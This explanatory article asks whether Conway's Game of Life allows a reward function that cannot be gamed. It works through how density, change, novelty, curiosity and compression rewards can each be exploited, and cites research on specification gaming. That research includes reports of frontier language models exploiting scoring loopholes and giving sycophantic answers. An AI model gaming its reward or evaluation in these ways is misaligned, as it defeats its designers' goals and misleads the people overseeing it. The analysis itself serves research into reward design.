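# Whether ungameable reward functions exist in simple artificial environments

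## What does it mean for a reward function to be gameable?

A reward function is a rule that gives an artificial agent a number for what it does. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains agents by trial and error to maximize the total of those numbers. An agent games its reward function when it scores well without doing what the designer wanted. The well-known cases come from video games, robot simulators and language models, which are so complicated that overlooked loopholes are not very surprising. In May 2020, Sudhanshu Kasewa raised the problem on the forum LessWrong for a much simpler world, a training environment he was considering building from Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and in his version an agent could change some of the cells at every step. Every simple reward he could think of looked exploitable.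 He did not rule out an ungameable one, and he wondered what flourishing would look like on the grid if each cell stood for a person, a family or a planet.

### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in the late 1960s, and a *Scientific American* column introduced it to the public in 1970. It runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. All cells update at once. Under the rule given in *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023), a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. Every other cell is dead in the next generation. The rule involves no chance, so the starting pattern determines everything that follows.

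Four patterns matter for the argument about rewards. The block, a 2 × 2 square of live cells, never changes, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Patterns that never change are called still lifes. The blinker is a row of three live cells that turns into a column and, one generation later, back into a row. The two end cells die because they have one live neighbour each, the middle cell survives because it has two, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle come alive because they have three. A pattern that returns to its starting arrangement in the same place is an oscillator, and its period is the number of generations this takes. The glider repeats its shape every four generations, shifted one cell diagonally, and keeps moving until something gets in its way. The Gosper glider gun stays in place and releases a new glider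 every 30 generations. It was the first known finite pattern that grows without limit.

### An agent on a nine-cell board

Life by itself has no player and no score. *Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021) adds a player, in an environment of the kind Kasewa described. The agent sees the entire grid and picks cells to toggle, and then the Life rule runs. The software returns a reward of zero at every step. The Life rule doesn't rank patterns, so anyone who wants the agent to pursue a goal has to add a reward.

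A board of 3 × 3 cells, with everything beyond the edge permanently dead, can illustrate the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A *state* is one complete arrangement of the board. Each of the nine cells can be alive or dead, so there are 2⁹ = 512 states. An *action* is what the agent may do before the board updates. It can flip one of the nine cells or do nothing, so there are ten actions. A *policy* is a rule for how the agent acts in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so there are 10⁵¹² of them. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and there are infinitely many of those.

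Add the reward function and the model is nearly complete. Researchers call it a Markov decision process, or MDP: the states, the actions, the probabilities of passing from one state to another (here always 0 or 1), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor, written γ, is a number that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. In the notation of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the return of a single run is

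G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the value of a policy π, written J(π), is the return one should expect from following it.

Take γ = 0.9, start from a horizontal blinker, and pay the agent one point for each live cell after every update. The policy of never touching anything collects 3 points per step, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A busier policy does better. It switches on the top-left corner, lets the board update, switches off the bottom cell, lets the board update again, and from then on leaves things alone:

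```
...      #..      ##.
###  →   ##.  →   ##.
...      .#.      ...
```

The board now holds a block. Under this policy, the board has had four live cells after every update, so the return is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

But suppose the designer wanted a board that keeps moving, and an accurate score would give one point for every cell that changes in a step. The blinker changes four cells each step, so leaving it alone is worth 40. The busy policy changes three cells, then two, then none after that, so it is worth 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. Rewarding live cells has taught the agent to replace the only moving pattern on the board with a square that never changes.

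### The reward the designer wants and the reward the agent gets

The *true reward* is the reward function that ranks policies as the designer would, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy reward* is the one the agent receives instead. On the nine-cell board, the proxy was the count of live cells and the true reward was the count of changes. These two functions are gameable by Skalse and colleagues' definition because they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

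In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built the same distinction into a set of small test worlds. In each world, the agent observes a reward function, while a hidden performance function scores what the designers actually want. The researchers could write the performance function because they had invented the worlds. They point out that outside such worlds it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes for, and neither the designer nor the agent has access to it.

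A policy can score well on a proxy reward while earning no true reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates this with a cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid containing four patches of dirt and a bin. The proxy imitates a cheap sensor and counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts the loads of dirt that reach the bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, which takes many steps, or throw a rug over it, which takes one. Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covers dirt and the one that delivers it averaged nearly the same proxy reward, 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards averaged 0 and 3.6.

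The best-known example in the field comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners for its score. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the race.

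Whether the boat did anything wrong depends on why it was trained. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, distinguish two purposes for which researchers use the same games. A researcher testing whether an algorithm can maximise a given score has no reason to mind a loophole, and may take its discovery as a sign that the algorithm is good, but the same loophole is a problem for a researcher who wants the task itself done. The agent cannot tell from the reward alone which purpose the researcher has. Leike and colleagues, who rebuilt the boat race on a grid, ask how an agent could know that moving back and forth over one tile is a less valid way to earn points than driving round the track.

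So "ungameable" has meaning only relative to an intended goal. If the designer of the nine-cell board had wanted live cells all along, the policy that builds a block would be a good solution. A reward function that defines the goal cannot be gamed, because the proxy and the true reward are the same function. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does cannot be gamed either, but it is useless. The interesting cases are rewards that capture only part of the goal. Kasewa wanted a reward of this kind, simple enough to compute quickly, that would stand for flourishing, which nobody has written down. He rejected his own candidates using an unwritten notion of cheating, and that notion was his true reward.

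Researchers who study gaming in language models also need a stated goal. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines hacking separately for each test environment, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a given strategy counts. In the sycophancy environment, a broad definition covers any flattering answer given for reasons other than truth, while a narrow one requires the model to sort users by how trusting they are and answer each group differently. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the hack in their written reasoning much less often under the narrow definition than under the broad one.

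The terms overlap. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions "hackable", which means the same as "gameable". Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without the intended outcome, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as another name for reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers keep "reward hacking" for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, even by a finished model. These differences matter little as long as one remembers that gameability is a property of a pair of reward functions and gaming is something an agent does, so a reward can be gameable without any agent gaming it.

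### Three questions in one

Asking whether there is an ungameable reward for the Game of Life runs together three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Whether an ungameable reward exists is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on more than the reward. In their account of the boat race, Dharna and colleagues observe that the boat would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been laid out a little differently or if there had been no lagoon. The same scoring rule can therefore be harmless on one course and exploitable on another. Anyone claiming that an ungameable reward exists has to specify the environment, the goal, and the policies the agent might follow. The policies matter because a reward that ranks two of them in the wrong order does no damage if the agent can never adopt one of them.

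Even if the reward exists, a designer may not be able to find it. On the nine-cell board, any reward function is a table of 512 × 10 = 5,120 numbers, and a patient designer who knew exactly what they wanted could fill it in. The default grid in Davis's environment has 128 × 128 cells, and the number of its possible states has 4,933 digits. Nobody could fill in a table that large, so the designer has to write a short rule instead. A short rule that covers so many states will treat many of them alike, whether or not the designer would.

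A goal that is easy to state may still be no help in training. In the dungeon game NetHack, the final aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, and a program can easily detect success. But Dharna and colleagues explain that success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it has nothing to learn from. People therefore train NetHack agents on a proxy, the game score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold, even though they know that rewarding only the final aim would be ungameable.

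A reward is gameable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but it may do no harm in practice if the agent never comes near that pair. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution to a slightly wrong specification, where a weaker one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that proxies for complex tasks are nearly always wrong somewhere. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations that an existing "base" policy visits, and derives a guaranteed minimum improvement in true reward when a penalty term restrains the optimisation. A reward could meet this requirement and still be gameable. But gaming is not rare among current systems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave frontier language models eight kinds of task with an exploitable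 score, and every model exploited it at a non-negligible rate in most of them.

### Why ask in a toy world

These questions are hard to separate in real systems. When a language model cheats on a programming task, the cause might be a bad reward, a misunderstanding, a bug in the test or something left over from earlier training. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most recent cases were discovered after the fact, in large proprietary systems that are impractical to retrain or take apart. They reused the grids of Leike and colleagues, rewritten as text for language models, because the failures there can be produced on demand and anyone can repeat the experiment.

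In a toy world the designer also knows every rule and can let the agent see the whole board, so neither unknown physics nor missing information can explain what the agent does. Experiments are also quick to run. Davis's simulator updates a 64 × 64 grid more than 20,000 times a second on a desktop computer, and Osei's basic training run lasted 500 episodes of 40 steps. Leike and colleagues saw their grids as a minimal safety check, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one.

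Even a designer who knows an environment's rules may not know which patterns they allow. A child can learn the rule of Life in a few minutes, and people have built working computers inside it, but for decades nobody knew whether it contained oscillators of every period. Brown and colleagues report that the last two gaps, at periods 19 and 41, were closed only in 2023, after years of computer searches. A pattern that nobody has seen yet could therefore turn out to be an easy way to score on a reward designed for Life.

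## What do simple reward functions for the Game of Life actually reward?

Kasewa's post and its replies propose several reward functions precise enough to analyse. One counts live cells, one measures how densely they fill the board, one penalises patterns that stand still, and one scores a hand-made list of good patterns. We can test each by asking which board would earn the most reward, a question that mathematicians and hobbyists have already largely answered for other reasons. Below, L is the number of live cells after an update, C is the number of cells that the update changed, and A is the number of cells on the board.

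### Counting live cells

The simplest candidate gives one point per live cell, R = L. On an unbounded board no pattern maximises it, because a larger pattern is always possible. Kasewa illustrated the problem with a glider gun. A Gosper gun emits a glider every 30 steps, and a glider always has five live cells, so an agent that builds one gun and then does nothing gets five more points per step with each new glider, forever. After 30,000 generations the gun has emitted a thousand gliders, which do nothing except move away from it.

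Conway, who invented the rule, did not know that such growth was possible. According to LibreTexts' *Conways conjecture*, he guessed that every starting pattern eventually settles down, and he described the gun as one of two kinds of pattern that would prove him wrong.

A gun is a poor way to earn this reward because its population grows only in proportion to time. Patterns called spacefillers grow with the square of time, spreading in all directions and leaving behind a solid region of alternating live and dead stripes. No untouched pattern can grow at a faster rate, because a cell can come alive only beside live cells, so the pattern can widen by at most one cell on each side per generation. Discounting keeps the return finite for both guns and spacefillers, since the weights γᵗ shrink faster than any power of t grows. But more live cells still mean more reward, so a competent agent with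 enough time would fill space with stripes.

Kasewa then restricted the question to a finite board, where the population cannot exceed A. There, rewarding the number of live cells, L, ranks all policies in the same order as rewarding density, R = L/A, because A is constant.

### Density at an instant and density that lasts

A full board has density 1 but lasts only one generation, because every interior cell has eight live neighbours and dies. According to the blog post *Longevity in Conway's Game of Life Revisited*, when a random 20 × 20 pattern starts with about 90% of its cells alive, almost everything inside the original square also dies off, although growth at the edges can continue outside it.

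An agent can fill the board without switching on every cell. Suppose every third column is alive and the rest are dead. Each live cell has two live neighbours, one above and one below, so it survives. Each dead cell touches exactly one live column, so it has three live neighbours and comes alive. One update takes the board from a third full to completely full, and the next empties it. Contributors to *high density predecessors of the full board*, a forum thread that HartmutHolzwart started in 2026, have been searching for other patterns that do this. One contributor, amling, found a 36-cell arrangement that, repeated across the plane, fills it after 58 generations. If a designer scored density once, at generation 58, an agent could earn the maximum score with a world that is empty at generation 59.

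Rewarding the agent at every step can make a lasting pattern worth more than the flash. Counted from the update that fills the board, the flash is worth 1 and nothing afterwards, whereas a pattern that keeps half the board alive forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The flash is worth more only if γ is below 0.5. An agent limited to one flip per step also cannot repeat the flash, because a lone live cell on an empty board dies at the next update.

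On a board whose opposite edges are joined and whose width is a multiple of three, an agent that may flip any number of cells can keep refilling the board indefinitely. After each update it switches off two columns in every three, and the next update turns them back on. The density is therefore 1 every time the software computes the reward. Depending on how many cells the agent may flip, the best policy for this formula may be to build something that lasts or to switch off two thirds of the cells at every step.

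If the agent has to leave the board alone once it has finished building, the question becomes how dense a lasting pattern can be. For still lifes on the infinite plane, the maximum density is 1/2, where density means the share of live cells in a square as the square grows without limit. Elkies (1999) proved in *The still-Life density problem and its generalizations* that no still life can exceed this. The proof uses only one of the conditions that define a still life, which is that no live cell has more than three live neighbours. Alternating live and dead columns reach this density, since each live cell has two live neighbours and each dead cell has six.

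*Using relaxations in Maximum Density Still Life* (Chu, Stuckey and Garcia de la Banda, 2009) gives a short proof that at most half of the cells in a still life can be alive. Every cell starts with two units of area. Live cells keep theirs, and dead cells give theirs to live cells that share an edge with them. A dead cell with one or two such neighbours gives one unit to each. If it has three, it gives one unit to each of the two that face each other, and if it has four, it gives nothing. Checking every arrangement of neighbours that a live cell in a still life can have shows that the cell receives at least two units in all but one. In that arrangement it receives only one, but it can always be paired with another live cell that has a unit to spare. Live cells therefore end up with at least four units each on average. Since the board holds only two units per cell, at most half of its cells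 can be alive.

Finite boards can do slightly better, because live cells at the edge also collect area from the empty row just outside. For an n × n square in an otherwise empty plane, the same accounting gives

L = n²/2 + n − W/4

where W is the "wastage", the area that no live cell needed. Maximising live cells then means minimising waste, nearly all of which occurs near the edges and corners. Earlier methods had stopped at n = 20. With this reformulation, Chu and Stuckey (2012), in *A complete solution to the Maximum Density Still Life Problem*, settled every size. Silver (2000), in *Maximum population of an n X n stable pattern*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences that others have since extended, lists the maxima, from which these are a selection:

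| Square | Most live cells in a still life | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 6 | 66.7% |
| 8 × 8 | 36 | 56.3% |
| 10 × 10 | 54 | 54.0% |
| 20 × 20 | 210 | 52.5% |
| 50 × 50 | 1,280 | 51.2% |

For n ≥ 55, the maximum number of live cells in a still life on an n × n board is within one cell of n²/2 + 17n/27 − 2, so the maximum density falls towards one half as the board grows. On the 3 × 3 board, the maximum is six cells, in a ring called the ship. The agent that turned a blinker into a block on that board ended with four live cells, two thirds of the maximum.

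An agent would be unlikely to find an exact optimum by chance. Chu and colleagues cite a count of 11 optimal boards among the 2¹⁹⁶ arrangements of a 14 × 14 square. People can now look up optimal boards, since Bookman's *In Search of Maximum Density Still Lifes* reports that enthusiasts have assembled an example for every size from 2 to 200. But the designer has a problem even if the agent never finds an optimum, because large boards of trimmed stripes already come close.

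Kasewa disliked the monotony of these boards. He compared the striped interior of a spacefiller to the humans used as batteries in the film *The Matrix*. The optimal patterns are more ornate than stripes but no livelier. Elkies shows a collection of still lifes with density exactly 1/2, with names such as chicken wire, onion rings and square waves, and nearly all repeat a small motif across the plane. The researchers' web page *Still Life* also gives periodic solutions for large finite squares.

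Oscillators might sustain a higher density than static patterns, since an oscillator can be crowded in one phase and sparse in another. Elkies describes a period-6 oscillator that is three quarters full in two of its phases, but no oscillator he knew of averaged more than 1/2 over a whole period. The glossary on the site *Conway's Game of Life* gives 1/2 as the conjectured limit on average density and 8/13 as the best proven bound. If the conjecture is right, rewarding lasting density on a large board can produce an average density of at most about 1/2, which the agent can achieve with a static pattern.

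### Penalising stillness

The natural fix is to reward cells that change, R = C, or to penalize live cells that don't. The count of changes was the true reward on the nine-cell board, but Kasewa wanted to reward flourishing, and the count is as easy to exploit as density when used as a measure of flourishing.

A blinker changes four cells at every step. If all the blinkers on a larger board point the same way at the same time, one fits in each 4 × 4 square without disturbing the others, because the gaps between them never contain a dead cell with three live neighbours. A quarter of the board then changes at every step, forever, but the board only alternates between two patterns.

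Elkies mentions a pattern that earns four times as much. In "Venetian blinds", two live columns alternate with two dead ones. Every live cell has five live neighbours and dies, while every dead cell has three and comes alive. All the cells flip at each step, so C = A, the maximum possible. The density stays at 1/2, which equals the highest known lasting density on a board with joined edges. A designer who added the two rewards together, in any proportion, to avoid both failures would therefore get a board of blinking stripes. Penalizing live cells that stay alive would not help, because this pattern has none.

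A more careful rule would look further back in time, for example by penalising any board that recurs within 100 generations. That catches the blinkers and the blinds, but it misses the kind of pattern Kasewa had in mind, long-period oscillators such as Karel's p177. LifeWiki's *Karel's p177* describes it as a 104-cell pattern, found in 2007, that ranges over a 62 × 62 square and repeats after 177 generations. Checking each cell separately would not expose it either. Life Lexicon's *Strict volatility* lists 177 among the periods with a known oscillator whose every active cell takes the full period to repeat.

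Karel's p177, a long-period oscillator, changes 215.3 cells per generation on average. In the same 62 × 62 square, 225 blinkers would change 900, so they would earn far more from a reward for change. The p177 would do well under a penalty for repetition because it takes 177 generations to repeat. A designer who switches from the reward to the penalty therefore only replaces one exploit with another.

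A longer window excludes more oscillators but never all of them, because Life has oscillators of every period, as Brown and colleagues showed. A much simpler pattern, a single glider, can also pass a long test for repetition. On a 128 × 128 board with joined edges, it takes 512 generations to return to its starting position, so a board with five live cells and 16,379 dead ones can pass a 500-generation test. The designer could go further and reward only states that have never occurred before. Raemon, another participant in the discussion, suggested something similar, but a reward for novelty has its own difficulties.

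### A list of good patterns

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed giving up on simplicity. He would write down at least ten patterns that seem good, among them gliders and glider guns, and run the world on a large finite board for a long finite time. If nᵢ is the number of copies of type i and dᵢ is how long they last, the score with ten types is

S = n₁d₁ × n₂d₂ × … × n₁₀d₁₀.

Multiplying the terms prevents an agent from specialising, because the score is zero if any type is missing. Kokotajlo admitted that the idea was inelegant but thought it better than it sounds. He argued that nobody can specify flourishing simply in the real world, so there is little reason to expect a simple specification in Life. He also thought that flourishing needs both order and disorder, with large structures that hold together but differ from one another and keep combining in new ways.

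The formula captures only part of that. Assume that every copy lasts for the whole run, so the durations are fixed, and that all ten types take up equal room, so the board has space for N objects in total. Take any two types with x and y copies, where x is at least y + 2, and replace one copy of the commoner type with one of the rarer. Their contribution to the product goes from xy to

(x − 1)(y + 1) = xy + (x − y − 1),

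which is larger. The agent can keep making such swaps until the numbers are as equal as possible. With N = 100, ten copies of each type give a factor of 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, while 19 copies of one type and nine of each of the others give about 7.4 billion. If the types differ in size, the same reasoning applies to the area each one occupies, and the best board gives every type a tenth of the space.

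The easiest way to get equal numbers of each pattern is to repeat a tile across the board that contains one copy of each type, with enough empty space to keep them apart. All the listed patterns are then present in the best proportions, but they never meet, so the board has the order that Kokotajlo wanted without the recombination.

Kokotajlo had foreseen the objection that a dense grid of listed patterns might game the score, but he doubted anyone could construct one. That seems too optimistic for still lifes and oscillators, which need only a margin of dead cells, as the field of blinkers shows. Guns and gliders are harder to fit in because a stream of gliders will wreck whatever it hits, but Life enthusiasts solved that problem long ago. The glossary on *Conway's Game of Life* describes "eaters", still lifes that can absorb a glider and recover, and credits Bill Gosper with discovering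 this ability in the most common eater in 1971. A tile can therefore hold a gun, an eater and the stream between them. Gliders from a Gosper gun are spaced seven and a half diagonal cells apart, so a lane of 75 cells holds about ten, and both the gun and its gliders would count under the designer's list. A loosely packed tile is enough to game the reward, even though the densest possible one may well be as hard to find as Kokotajlo supposed.

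His doubt is more convincing as a claim about what an agent would learn. The product stays at zero until all ten types are on the board together, so an agent that has made nine of them gets the same reward as for an empty board. An agent learning by trial and error has no reward to learn from until it makes a complete set by accident. It might never discover the tile, but for the same reason it might never learn to earn the score in the way Kokotajlo hoped.

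Kokotajlo suggested several amendments, one of which was to list bad patterns as well as good ones. A designer could then rule out particular cheats, including any tile they had thought of, but an agent could still fill the space with something on neither list. Another was to count each type only once. Copies would then add nothing, so an agent would need only one of each type, and nothing else on the board would affect the score. He also raised the use of logarithms. Taking the logarithm of the whole score would turn the product into a sum of logarithms without changing which board scores highest. The hundredth copy would add far less to the score than the second, and adding 1 to each factor first would also give an agent partial credit for an incomplete set. That could make learning easier, but the agent would still be learning to build equal numbers of everything.

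Kasewa's objections were about diversity and computation. A list written in advance can reward only the kinds of variety its writer thought of, which is a serious limit because people were still finding new kinds of oscillator half a century after Conway invented the game. Recognising patterns also takes many passes over the board, whereas counting live cells takes one. A glider can appear in 16 arrangements, two shapes in eight orientations each, so on a 128 × 128 board a straightforward search makes 262,144 comparisons at every step just to count gliders. Faster methods exist, but Kasewa wanted a reward quick enough to compute millions of times in training.

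### Cheating, and what a cell stands for

Raemon thought the trouble lay in Kasewa's question, which seemed to him to rely on an unwritten notion of cheating. The real goal, as he read it, was something like the most interesting outcome that doesn't feel like a cheat. A person can apply that standard to a finished board but cannot compute it, so the designer learns from each rejected proposal one more thing they object to, but not how many objections remain. Raemon suspected that an important part of answering the question was working out which of Kasewa's assumptions were valid.

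One of those assumptions was that live cells could stand for people. Taken literally, it changes which of the boards above look like failures. In a dense still life, nobody dies and nobody is born. That may be dull, but it is not obviously worse than Venetian blinds, in which the entire population dies every generation and an equal number of new people are born in neighboring cells. A reward for change counts deaths as much as births. Someone who objects more to the still life is probably no longer thinking of cells as people.

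Raemon suggested that a cell is more like an atom than a life. A glider, for example, always has five live cells, but after twelve generations it occupies none of the cells it started with. Yet an observer would still call it the same glider. If a life in this world is a pattern of that sort, counting live cells measures only the amount of matter, and a reward for flourishing must first identify which patterns are alive. Kokotajlo's list does this for ten hand-picked kinds of pattern.

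## Do rewards for novelty or complexity escape the problem?

Several people in the LessWrong discussion converged on a reward that gives a finite board one point for each distinct state it passes through before repeating one, without specifying what a good board looks like. The Life rule is deterministic and a board of A cells has only 2ᴬ states, so an untouched board must eventually return to an earlier state and then cycle. The score is the number of states before the cycle plus the number in it. This prevents the exploits that worked against rewards for density and change, because a still life scores 1 however dense it is, and the Venetian blinds score 2.

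Any reward for novelty depends on a rule for when two things count as different. The rule here is the strictest possible, since two boards count as different if even one cell differs.

### Counting distinct states

To exploit it, place six oscillators on the board, far enough apart that they never touch, with periods 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The whole board repeats only when all six are back at their starting positions at the same moment, so the number of generations must be a multiple of all six periods. As these are different primes, the smallest such number is their product:

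2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030.

All 30,030 of those board states are new, but every cell repeats within 13 generations, so by then each oscillator has done everything it will ever do. After that, the board shows only new combinations of old positions. Brown and colleagues call such combinations "trivial" oscillators. Their list of the first known oscillator of each period shows that people had found all six components of this exploit by 1977.

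Each additional oscillator with a new prime period multiplies the score by that prime. Adding one of period 17 raises the score to 510,510, and then adding one of period 19 raises it to 9,699,690. The supply of factors is unlimited, since Brown and colleagues proved that Life has oscillators of every period.

The proof also includes a single mechanism that can earn any score from 43 upwards. In 2013 Mike Playle discovered the Snark, a small arrangement of still lifes that turns a glider through 90 degrees and then recovers. Four Snarks can send gliders round a closed track forever, and lengthening the track lengthens the period. With eight evenly spaced gliders on the shortest track in the proof, the pattern repeats after 43 generations, when each glider reaches the place of the next. With only one glider, it repeats after a full lap of 344 generations, so a reward for distinct states gives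 the emptier track a higher score.

| Pattern | Distinct states |
|---|---|
| Any still life | 1 |
| Venetian blinds | 2 |
| Snark track with eight gliders | 43 |
| Karel's p177 | 177 |
| Snark track with one glider | 344 |
| One glider on a 128 × 128 board with joined edges | 512 |
| Six separate oscillators | 30,030 |
| The same six, plus periods 17 and 19 | 9,699,690 |

The theorem is about an infinite plane, and a board of fixed size has room for only some of these patterns. The theorem does not show which pattern scores highest on a given board. That pattern might be interesting, but its high score is not evidence that it is.

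A designer could require at least one cell to take the full cycle to repeat. That excludes the six separate oscillators, but not pairs of oscillators that barely interact. Brown and colleagues describe such pairs, placed so that a single cell between them switches on when both are in the right position. A period-4 and a period-5 oscillator joined in this way give a cell of period 20. Life enthusiasts faced the same difficulty when filling in the list of periods, and at one time they considered such pairs "too boring to count". A stricter rule would require every active cell to take the full cycle, but a systematic construction meets that requirement for all periods from 949 upwards.

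An agent that keeps acting doesn't need oscillators. In Davis's environment it can change any cells in a 64 × 64 area at every step. That area divides into 256 squares of 4 × 4 cells, each with room for one block and a margin. Blocks never change by themselves, so the agent can count in binary by adding or removing one block per step, in an order that goes through all 2²⁵⁶ arrangements without repeating any. It would collect a point per step for longer than any computer will run.

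### Paying for surprise

Storing every state an agent has visited is impractical in a large world, and treating every tiny difference as new is undesirable anyway. Many researchers therefore reward prediction error instead. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the model's error. In Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the reward for moving from observation x to x′ by action a is

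r = −log p(x′ | x, a),

where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. (In practice, they computed it on a compressed version of the image.) An event that the model considered certain earns nothing, and an unlikely one earns a lot.

Curiosity rewards work surprisingly well in video games. Agents that received no score from the game discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., and one version outscored a random agent in about three quarters of 48 Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out their games so that progress leads to new sights. A curious agent also learns to avoid dying, because death sends it back to a familiar place. But curiosity doesn't always serve the game's purpose. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, they learned to keep the rally going, eventually for so long that the emulator malfunctioned and began cycling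 through background colours.

The well-known failure is the "noisy TV", a screen that shows one of k equally likely pictures at each step. Even a perfect model can only give each picture a probability of 1/k, so the agent earns log k per step for as long as it watches, while everything it can learn to predict eventually earns nothing. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious ones usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a TV and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the TV experiment more starkly, reporting that the agent stops moving and switches channels forever.

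A reward for surprise fails in the Game of Life in one of two ways, even though the game has no random events. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, which have only 512 possible arrangements, and a model that has learned the outcome of each never makes another error. Every board then earns zero, so the reward is trivial and cannot distinguish a glider gun from an empty grid. If the model is too weak to learn the rule, or has to predict many generations ahead, its errors will be largest on turbulent boards. An agent can then collect reward by keeping the board turbulent, just as it could by watching a television that shows random noise. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor model or a restricted view produces the same trap as real randomness.

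### Repairs to curiosity

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the problem with random events emerged almost immediately. One fix measures the error only on features of the world that the agent can influence. This removes the reward for watching a noisy television, but fails if the agent can change the channel. Another fix estimates how much of the error is noise and subtracts it, but the agent must watch the noise for some time before the estimate is useful.

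A third repair rewards learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines the reward as the logarithm of the error expected from the previous version of the model minus the logarithm of the current error. If an update halves the error on some event, the agent earns log 2. On a random screen the error stays the same, so the expected reward is about zero from the start.

Hou and colleagues compared learning progress with six other methods in a simulated car on a hill. They measured coverage, the share of possible positions and speeds each agent explored, then added an action that froze the car and returned random readings. Coverage fell from 91% to 13% for the method based on controllable features, but only from 77% to 67% for learning progress, the best result with noise. Without noise, four of the six other methods explored more than learning progress did. Its theoretical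 guarantee assumes noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and Hou and colleagues call robust exploration in noisy worlds an open problem.

The more serious weakness, if the goal is to reward flourishing, is that learning ends. In Life, a model that has learned the rule can make no further progress, so this reward also becomes zero everywhere. That suits the purpose of Hou and colleagues, who wanted a temporary bonus to help an agent find some other reward.

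A noisy TV doesn't always hurt an agent's performance much when the agent also has another goal. In a small grid world in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a curiosity bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the TV as an agent trained by a different method, even after it had found the goal. But its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

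### Measuring complexity

Christopher Langton's λ cannot serve as a reward for structure if the agent can change only the pattern on the board, because λ depends only on the rule. Langton, who founded the field of artificial life in 1987, popularised the idea that interesting behaviour occurs at the "edge of chaos", between rules under which everything freezes and rules under which everything dissolves into disorder. His measure is the share of entries in a rule's table that produce a live cell. In Life, 140 of the 512 entries do, so λ is about 0.27 for every pattern.

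The obvious measure of a single board's complexity is the length of its shortest description, or Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute this exactly, but the size of the board's compressed file gives an upper bound. A blank board compresses to almost nothing. Random static scores highest because it has no regularities for a compression program to use.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, looked for a measure that is low for both order and noise. They tested it on a cellular automaton of cream mixing into coffee. The top half of a grid starts as cream and the bottom half as coffee, and at each step one randomly chosen pair of unlike neighbours swaps places. The pattern is simple at first, complicated while tendrils of cream reach into the coffee, and simple again once everything is evenly mixed. To measure "apparent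 complexity", they averaged the grid over small squares, which removes fine noise, then sorted the averages into three shades and measured the compressed size of the result. The measure rose and then fell, as they had hoped.

The measured complexity also rose and fell in a second model, where it should have stayed low. In that model, the cream particles move independently and can share a cell, so every cell in a row has the same expected amount of cream. The grid size and elapsed time are therefore enough to calculate roughly what the blurred picture looks like. The measured complexity came from sorting the cells into shades. Where a smooth gradient crosses the boundary between two shades, tiny fluctuations push neighbouring cells to one side or the other, and the compression program has to record the resulting ragged line. Aaronson and colleagues increased the number of shades to seven and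 moved any cell within one shade of the most common value in its row to that value. This removed the false complexity from the second model, while the first model still showed a peak.

That correction is reasonable for a cup of coffee, where nothing is trying to raise the score, but it would not hold against an agent. It works along rows because the cream starts on top, so a gradient running from left to right would still produce ragged lines. An agent could also use a more general exploit, making the noise coarser than the blur. In Life, it could divide the board into patches wider than the blurring square, fill a random half of them with blocks and leave the others empty. The blurred picture would then be a random mosaic that hardly compresses, even though nothing on the board ever moves. For a given blur, the score would grow with the area of the board, whereas the peak in the coffee automaton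 grew only with the length of its side.

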